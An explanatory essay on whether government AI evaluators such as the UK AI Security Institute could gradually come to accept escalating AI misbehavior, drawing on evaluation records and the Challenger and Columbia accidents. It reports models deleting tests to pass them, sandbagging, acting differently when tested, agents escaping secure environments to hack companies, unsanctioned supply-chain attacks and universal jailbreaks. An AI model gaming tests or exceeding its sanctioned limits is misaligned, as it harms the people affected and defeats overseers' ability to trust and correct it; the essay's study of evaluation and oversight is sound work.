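# Can a stable government AI evaluator drift toward accepting escalating AI behavior?

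## What does a government AI evaluator do, and what would it mean for it to drift?

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models it did not build and reports what it finds. It tests large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and release. Britain founded the first such body in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that this was because most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret national security knowledge that only a government holds.

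The founders wanted the institute to be a "permanent feature" of the field. One advantage of permanence is that staff who tested earlier models can notice when a fault is getting worse. But after years of seeing that fault, they may also have come to accept worse versions of it as normal.

### One test from start to finish

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year, describes the steps in detail. (The institute, AISI for short, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.) Parts of the routine have probably changed since that first year, but the order of the steps is still a useful guide.

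Before the model arrives, staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Senior colleagues and outside advisers review all of it. AISI calls this preregistration, a term from experimental science. It does this mainly because a release is often imminent and staff don't want to be designing tests in the last week. Preregistration also commits the testers to a way of reading the results before they have seen any, though only partly, because the final prompts and settings stay open until they have the model.

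The developer then grants access. AISI asks for the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further on particular tasks. Refusals can hide an ability from testers, and a determined attacker may find a way around them. American practice is similar. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US testing center, reported in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. AISI also seeks regular talks with the developer's own testers, their internal results, and a guarantee that the developer will not log the institute's tests.

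The evaluator then gives the model tasks. In cyber attack tests, the model works as an agent, meaning that it has software tools and acts over many steps, and it must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In biology and chemistry tests, it answers questions for which experts have written scoring guides. A second AI model grades the answers, and human experts score a share of them to check the grader. Staff test safeguards by trying to break them. The model's conduct is the newest and least settled area of testing. The 2023 founding paper listed the abilities and tendencies that worried the UK government most, including deceiving human operators, copying itself without permission and adapting to people's attempts to intervene.

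How hard the testers look depends on what they find first. AISI described three tiers:

- Light testing is automated. The runs take a few days, and the whole process with checks and a report takes one to two weeks.
- Standard testing adds manual work by specialists and takes one to two weeks. It begins when the automated results suggest a relevant rise in ability compared with the previous best model.
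- Elevated testing can take several weeks and brings in full teams of experts, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model's help. Large jumps or worrying results set it off.

AISI presented these tiers as an ideal it had not fully reached. It also wanted to set thresholds, which are levels of capability or misbehavior at which an evaluator, developer or government has said it will act. AISI hoped to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, but at the time of writing it had only begun.

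Finally, the evaluator reports its findings. It tells the developer before release, so that the developer can still fix problems, and it also tells ministers and officials. Under its founding paper, the institute shares findings with regulators, other governments and the public where it judges that appropriate. Developers also make some findings public in "system cards", documents that describe a new model and its tests. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities. In those cases the developer writes the account that outsiders read. Nobody in this process gives the model a pass or a fail, and AISI has never aimed to declare a system safe.

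### What the three bodies may demand

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside Britain's science and technology ministry, and its website lists more than 100 technical staff. It can't demand anything from developers, so its access depends on their voluntary pledges, and its founding paper gives it no responsibility for release decisions. It does have standing, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Because it keeps testing, it can also publish comparisons over time. One showed that recent models that anyone can download match the cyber abilities of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

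The US center is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). It was still publishing through NIST under that name in late November, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for evaluators. The center tests models under agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. Testers from across the government take part, and the agreements allow for classified work. But Transformer pointed out that nobody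 in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed the results.

A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), left this voluntary arrangement in place. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered based on their cyber abilities, and the order expressly does not authorize any compulsory license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this could leave gaps if a major developer declines, the definition of covered models is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

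Even so, the American government has taken a model off the market. On June 12, ten days after the president signed that order, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials had told it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and DW reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. On June 26, while they were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is now voluntary in name only. That seems a fair description of the pressure on developers, but the pressure does not come from the testing center. Its staff had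 apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the suspension, with little effect on the decision. Three bills before Congress would give a new Commerce Department regulator the power to block a dangerous model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and on paper it has the firmest powers of the three. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the law or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model. It can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.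 However, a developer does not need the Office's approval before releasing a model.

### Behavior that escalates

Escalating behavior is misbehavior that becomes more frequent or more serious from one model to the next. It differs from growing ability. A model that gets better at finding security flaws in software is more capable, and perhaps more dangerous if misused, but it has not misbehaved.

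Cheating is one behavior that can escalate. A tester asks a model to repair a program so that it passes a set of checks, and sometimes the model deletes the checks instead. If one model does this in 2% of runs and a model two generations later does it in 10%, the behavior has escalated in frequency.

A model's violations of set limits can also become more serious without becoming more frequent. Suppose the tester tells a model to work only inside one folder. An early model opens a file in the folder next door. A later model breaks the limit no more often, but when it does, it finds a password and logs in to another company's computer. Real cases have been at least that serious. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked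 into companies. Testers can easily count violations once they agree on what to count, but seriousness has no natural unit, so their judgment of it has much more room to drift.

### Four ways for a standard to move

Drift is a gradual, unannounced move toward tolerating more, without evidence that the risk is lower. A minister who openly loosens a rule and defends the decision may be wrong, but the standard has not drifted. It also has not drifted if an evaluator stops worrying about a fault after good evidence that the fault is harmless. Drift does not require bad faith. It could come about through normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a known anomaly as acceptable because it has not yet caused disaster, or through regulatory capture, in which a public body's decisions come to favor the interests of the industry it oversees.

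A standard for AI models has several moving parts, and it can slip in any of them.

Measurement drifts when the test changes so that the same conduct produces a milder result. An evaluator might retire the tasks on which models cheated most, because those tasks look old, and never run the new tasks on the old models. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) try to draw out a model's full abilities with better prompts and tools, and the institute has acknowledged that how much of this work it can do for each model affects how well the results compare. If the testing window shrinks with each release, the results may look flat when the true trend is rising.

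Drift of criterion is a change in what the evaluator considers worrying, even though its measurements remain accurate. The evaluator comes to regard a cheating rate that once led to an urgent meeting as typical for models of this class. Some definitions have this change built in. The Center for American Progress observed that "frontier" models, which get the most scrutiny, are those that match or exceed today's most advanced systems, so the term is a moving benchmark. A model that would have easily qualified two years ago may not qualify now, although its abilities are the same.

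Drift in reporting changes what the evaluator tells others. The testers find the same thing and are just as worried, but "cheated in 7% of runs" becomes "broadly in line with earlier models", or a finding moves from the public report to a private letter. A rule that lets an institute share results where appropriate makes this easy to justify. Drift is gradual, so a sudden order from above is different. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US center from publishing its assessments, so readers lost information all at once.

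Drift in response happens when people do less about the same kind of finding over time. A developer might delay its release by two weeks the first time, promise a fix in the next version a few models later, and eventually stop answering the evaluator's emails. Much of this is outside the evaluator's control, especially where it cannot stop a release. But the evaluator does decide whether to test again, move up to a more intensive tier of testing, or contact a minister.

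### An invented example

The figures below are invented. An evaluator tests five successive models from one developer and records how often each commits a particular misbehavior, such as deleting the checks it was supposed to pass. It compares each new model with a baseline, which is either an earlier result or a fixed standard. The evaluator is considering two rules with different baselines. Under the first, it raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled since the last model, and under the second, it does so if the rate is above 5%.

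| Model | Share of runs with the misbehavior | Compared with the last model | Compared with the first model | Doubling rule | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – | – | – | no alarm |
| 2 | 3% | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | no alarm | no alarm |
| 3 | 4.5% | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | no alarm | no alarm |
| 4 | 6.75% | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | no alarm | alarm |
| 5 | 10.1% | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | no alarm | alarm |

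The doubling rule never fires, although the rate has grown fivefold, because it compares each model only with the previous one. If the rate keeps growing by half with each model, the ninth model will misbehave in more than half of its runs, and the rule will still flag nothing. The problem is the moving baseline, since the same rule would fire at the third model if it compared each result with the first model's.

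Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose the evaluator runs each model 400 times and sees about 8, 12, 18, 27 and 40 cases in successive models. By the usual statistical test, none of the four increases is large enough to rule out luck. A careful analyst could write "no significant change" after each one and be correct every time. But the difference between the first model and the fifth is nearly five times its standard error, which is far too large to plausibly be luck.

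AISI's early trigger for closer testing was somewhat similar, since it was based on a model's improvement over the previous best model. The similarity is limited, because the trigger concerned ability and only determined how closely AISI tested a model. AISI also compares models with human performance, which doesn't change with each release.

A fixed line also has weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the 5%, and it may be the wrong number. Even if the alarm goes off at the fourth model, that doesn't ensure anyone will act on it. The evaluator's staff could raise the line to 8%, swap the tasks for easier ones, describe the rise as modest, or send the alarm to a developer who has stopped replying.

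Supporters of a permanent evaluator expect its continuity to protect the baseline, because someone there will still have the first model's 2% result on file and will ask about it. Skeptics think the baseline will shift until 10% looks ordinary, because the evaluator depends on developers and will get used to seeing the fault.

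## Why would a permanent public evaluator keep the baseline steady?

In the invented example, each rise from one model to the next could have been chance, but the rise from the first model to the last almost certainly was not. A permanent evaluator can compare the last model with the first because it tested the early models itself and kept the results.

A developer can do the same for its own models, usually with better access to them. But it can't easily run its private tests on competitors' unreleased models, which makes an industry-wide problem harder to detect. If every company's models cheat a little more each year, a developer that compares its models with its rivals' will find that they are about average. An evaluator with several years of results from all the companies would notice that the average was getting worse.

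A government evaluator also has no model to sell. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested in simulations whether it would attempt supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. AISI turned off the filters that normally block such activity. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for Astra. OpenAI's safety overview said Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI was describing restrictions in general and AISI tested one kind of attack. But someone who read only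 OpenAI's summary would think that violations were simply becoming less common.

### What AISI has measured across generations

The main example of a long public record is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of testing and more than 30 models. These are some of its comparisons:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
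| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Length of cyber task that models can complete | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | 60% above them (2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
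| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Some of the models are older than AISI, so the institute must have gone back to test them. Its charts mostly track the best result so far, so the lines never fall. That is reasonable for showing what the best available model can do, but it would be a poor way to track misbehavior, because the charts would not show an improvement in a developer's latest model.

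The jailbreak result needs more care than the others. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. AISI's tester broke the earlier model with a publicly known trick but had to develop a new attack for the later one. Both attacks worked well, with success rates of 98% and 89%, so the roughly 40-fold increase in effort looks like real progress. But the comparison covers only two models, which AISI did not name, in one of the areas developers defend most heavily.

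Other comparisons in the same report are less encouraging. One recent model took about ten times as long to break as another. A single model took five hours to break for biological requests but ten minutes for other kinds. A different pair of models might have shown a flat or downward trend. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, a result that could easily come to seem routine.

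Almost everything in the table concerns ability or safeguards. This weakens the case for continuity, because supporters claim that a permanent evaluator will notice when misbehavior grows. The 2025 report's evidence on conduct was closer to a snapshot than a trend. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts, the full records of past test runs, for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The Astra result nine months later is closer to the evidence supporters need, because AISI compared three models from one developer on the same kind of conduct. AISI has also begun to track how easily a monitor can catch a misbehaving model, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,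 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the trends report. In late November 2026, its blog still listed no second edition, but the institute had updated parts of the record separately. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, contained the most important update. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. A new evaluator would have seen that these two models were very capable, but would have had no earlier results of its own to show that progress was speeding up.

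### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, while closed models stay on their developers' servers. An evaluator can measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. This requires comparable results for the older models.

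The trends report's figure for the general lag, four to eight months, came from outside data. In July 2026, AISI published its own measurement, for cyber abilities only, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model was GLM-5.2, released that June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These two results gave the lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier, which was shorter than in 2025.

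The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 better than the other open model AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer tests of that kind.

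The lag matters because it gives defenders some time to prepare before the same abilities circulate without a company's safeguards. It may not keep shrinking. No open model had yet matched the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warned against assuming that one soon would. Later in July, the British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight, on the same network attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, which is broadly consistent with AISI's cyber figure.

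### What it takes to compare generations

Tests become less informative as models improve. AISI's collection of short cyber tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so a much stronger model would have got the same score.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out mathematically what happens to an evaluator in this position. They put danger on a single scale and assume that the evaluator reports the highest level any of its tests detects. Let T be the model's true level and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The probability that the evaluator reports a level no higher than y is then

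exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T.

This is the chance that the tests miss everything between y and T. If sensitivity is 2 at every level, the evaluator's estimate falls short by about half a unit on average, however dangerous the model becomes. But if the evaluator has no tests above a certain level, sensitivity there is zero. Its estimate then stops rising even as the model becomes more dangerous, and any further rise in the true level increases the error by the same amount.

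The remedy is to add harder tasks before the old ones become useless, and to run both sets on some of the same models. AISI's collection has grown to 96 tasks, but the July comparison used a subset of 70 so that the new results could be compared with the old ones. The British and American evaluators also use an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model on one scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time. Models tested on different tasks can be placed on the same scale if enough other models were tested on both sets. Less overlap makes the estimates less certain, and Kimi K3's had a wider margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

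Evaluators may struggle to replace tests fast enough. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far, and both Astra models had already solved it. The paper covers only those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, so for now the new test provides little basis for comparison with older results.

A fair comparison also requires equal effort to draw out what each model can do, which is hard to achieve. In its main cyber comparisons over time, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes), but newer models make better use of extra tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for leading models from the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the frontier, the higher limit raised the length of task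 that a model could do with 80% reliability from roughly two hours to 14. An evaluator could therefore keep its test the same for years and still understate the growth in capability, by more with each generation. Tests of misbehavior may have the same problem, since longer runs give a model more chances to break a rule.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing model generations over a wide range of inference budgets. They tested three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same tools, prompts and limits, and reported how scores changed as the models used more tokens. The newer models usually did better when they had large budgets. AISI now also tests at several budgets, although this costs more.

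Testers also improve with practice, which can make a new model's gains look larger than they are. Two weeks of work on prompts and tools raised one model's score on a set of AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If AISI had used the better setup only on the next model, it would have attributed its staff's progress to that model.

Evaluators need access to old models as well as old scores. If testers develop a better test for cheating in 2026, they will want to run it on models from 2024, which the developer may have retired. AISI generally accesses closed models through the developer's servers, so it depends on the developer to keep them running. Even a model that is still available may have changed. AISI has acknowledged testing later versions of some pre-2025 models, so it may have understated the pace of progress. In 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first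 model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, a clear improvement on the version AISI had tested earlier. Open-weight models make better reference points because an evaluator can keep its own copy unchanged.

Saved transcripts can partly replace a retired model because testers can search them for misbehavior that nobody was checking for at the time. Success rates alone aren't enough. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that two models with similar scores may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Even with full transcripts, testers can't learn what the old model would have done in situations it never faced.

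Finally, the grading has to stay the same. If a model's task is to find a hidden flag, a simple program can check the answer, so the standard is unlikely to shift. But AISI uses AI models to grade laboratory instructions and troubleshooting advice, and it is still working on how to check those graders. If a developer retired one of them and AISI switched to a more lenient model, scores could rise with no change in the models under test. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed grader, GPT-4o-mini, for the two benchmarks that needed one. However, an old grader may fail to recognize a very good answer, or clever cheating, from a much newer model. In the Astra simulations, AI models also played the surrounding computer systems, so replacing them could change the test.

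### Good records and good judgment

An evaluator could solve all these problems and still get used to what it was seeing, as skeptics expect. Its staff see every small increase, whereas a newcomer who saw only the latest figure might be appalled. A long-running evaluator has also had more time to adjust. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on "three years of experience" with advanced models. That experience is a good reason for developers to take the advice seriously, but faults could also have become familiar over those three years. The people who remember the early models may leave too, though the files remain. Officials at the US center, for example, were set to leave for the White House.

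Supporters can reply that a written record doesn't depend on how the staff feel about it. A journalist or a parliamentary committee can compare the first result with the latest and ask why nobody acted. Other testers can also check the trend. AISI used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to calculate that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. That is close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. METR's work also suggests that a long record doesn't have to come from a government.

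This reply applies only to results that outsiders can see. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that until December 2025 the institute shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented the report as a step toward transparency, but AISI left the models and companies unnamed and withheld details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Readers learn that one model took 40 times as long to jailbreak as another, but they can't repeat the comparison or ask about a different pair. AISI's 2026 cyber publications are much easier to check because they name the models and give the number of tasks and the token limits. Outsiders have far less evidence about misbehavior, because AISI has only recently begun to publish comparisons between model generations.

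## How do careful experts come to accept what once alarmed them?

NASA had years of records on a fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and people who knew that history well kept approving launches. On January 28, 1986, the fault destroyed the shuttle Challenger and killed all seven people aboard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions behind the accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process normalization of deviance, in which behavior that outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation" (quoted in Times Higher Education). Most of the insiders were competent engineers who argued over data, held formal reviews and signed the results.

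### How the limit for burned seals moved

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, supervised by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, reported in 1986 that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any burn on a ring therefore meant that the joint was not working as designed.

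The first warning came in 1977, before the shuttle had flown. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the metal around the rings would press together when the motor lit, but in a test it spread apart. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for his superior to sign, one warning of catastrophic failure, but the commission found no reply to either.

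The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, produced the first burned ring. Gas had burned 0.053 inches into it, the deepest burn ever found on a primary ring in a joint between segments. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the final review before the next launch.

In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted part of Ray's argument, that the backup ring might not seal once rising pressure had bent the joint. They changed the joint's official rating to show that a single failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the backup to work in all but the worst cases.

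The limit on acceptable damage changed after a flight in February 1984 damaged two joints. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and it attributed the damage to hot gas shooting through small holes in the putty and burning the rings where it hit them. Thiokol calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held under high pressure. NASA approved the next flight on that basis, accepting that some erosion might occur. Damage of up to 0.090 inches was now within expectations, although previously none had been expected.

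The margin between those two figures was about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that the margin had been wide, because rings could seal with 0.125 inches missing and the deepest burn in that type of joint was 0.053 inches. But managers had relied on a different figure in the earlier reviews.

Meanwhile a safety check was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to confirm the rings sealed. In early 1984 they officially raised the pressure in the joints between segments to 200 pounds per square inch, and the stronger blast blew more holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in those joints, but more than half of the later flights did. In the joints at the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as technicians raised the pressure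 in two steps. Witnesses from both organizations told the commission they had known the check could cause erosion. They kept it because they needed to be sure the rings sealed.

In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found black soot between two rings and the first signs of heat on a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made this kind of leak more likely, and called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Marshall's briefing on the problem was 18 pages long at one stage of the review, but by the final review at headquarters it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

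Then, in June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had burned 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to burn the backup ring. Mulloy told the commission that the maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed. He placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights. The managers believed that a weak leak check had missed a bad seal and that a stronger check would prevent a repeat.

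Some engineers were by now very worried. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people. Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's work on the ignition system, began an October report with "HELP!" and came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors. Yet in December, with the repair work unfinished, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, testified that he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called that entry an error.

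The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the cold flight a year earlier. Thiokol's management reversed the recommendation. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

The managers who discussed temperature that night looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was clear. Rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission put the joint temperature at Challenger's launch at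 31°F, and a joint in the right booster failed.

### Why each step looked justified

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan's explanation emphasizes procedure more than recklessness. Her book describes a repeated cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each review started from the conclusion of the one before. NASA changed what it considered an acceptable joint several times without noticing how far it had moved from the original design. The doubling rule in the invented example has the same weakness.

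*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, explains why the damage did not cause more alarm. Flights with little or no damage often followed damaged ones, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When something fell outside their limits, such as the soot in January 1985, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Once damage became frequent, people took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

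Schedule pressure contributed too. NASA needed to meet its launch dates partly to secure funding from Congress. It halted flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay launches to fully study an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had followed every procedure also believed they had done all they could for safety. Normalization is therefore hard to catch with an ordinary audit, because an auditor checking for signatures would have found most of them in place.

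The rule-following account fits the decisions of 1984 better than those of 1985. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and apparently it never did. The engineers' warnings in 1985 were also much more explicit than the mixed signals of earlier years. By then, part of the problem was that the people most alarmed could not get their concerns to the people making the decisions.

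### Feynman's objection

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the officials' reasoning. An experiment had shown that a ring failed when it was cut one full radius deep. Because erosion had reached only a third of the radius, officials said they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman compared the ring to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or hidden flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. In the same way, erosion was evidence that something was wrong with the joint, and its depth on past flights did not guarantee its depth on the next one. Nobody fully understood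 why the damage varied so much, so nobody could rule out a burn three times as deep.

A mathematical model seemed to provide that understanding. It predicted erosion from the heat of the gas jet, but its developers had chosen the formula to fit data on a similar material, and some of those data points were twice as high as the fitted curve. The strength of the jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. Feynman thought it was fine to make such a model, but he objected to believing its answer without considering the uncertainties.

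A safe flight is some evidence of safety, but two dozen safe flights could not have ruled out a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Working engineers estimated the risk at roughly that level, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000.

Feynman found a similar slide in the rules for the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the O-rings. The original rule apparently required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the operating time that NASA wanted to certify. NASA replaced so many parts that it began applying the rule to components instead. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A cautious limit would have been half that time, but NASA set the limit at the full 1,375 seconds. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade, not a cracked one, should count as a failure. By that definition, no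 engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that the argument might be correct, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Still, the required margin had disappeared without anyone openly deciding to give it up.

### The same pattern in 2003

NASA changed a great deal after Challenger, reviewing its list of critical parts and setting up data systems to track anomalies over time. But on February 1, 2003, it lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let hot gas in as the shuttle returned to Earth.

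The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the foam problem back to the first flight. The design requirements barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, but Columbia returned from its first mission, in 1981, with so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles. Over the life of the program, shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. As the shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to treat the dents as a maintenance job between flights.

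Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. The board confirmed seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with usable pictures, including the one that destroyed Columbia. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case without recording that it had fixed the cause. After another in 1992, one office called the damage an accepted risk, and a second office decided the foam loss was not a safety issue.

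In October 2002, a piece from the same ramp hit part of a booster and left a dent about four inches wide and three inches deep. NASA had logged every earlier loss it knew of as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. This time managers asked for a report instead, and they let its deadline slip until after Columbia's next mission. During that mission, engineers asked for satellite images of the damaged wing. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage could be repaired after landing.

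The board compared NASA's store of past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. One of NASA's reforms may have contributed to this. After Challenger, the agency had begun to label familiar problems "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Familiar problems, including foam, then got less attention. The board also found no series of increasingly worried memos like those the booster engineers had written before Challenger.

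Vaughan's theory fits Columbia well, but the board's agreement is not fully independent support, because Vaughan wrote the chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger. The history of the foam comes from a separate chapter based largely on NASA's documents. Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, also noticed the similarity between the accidents.

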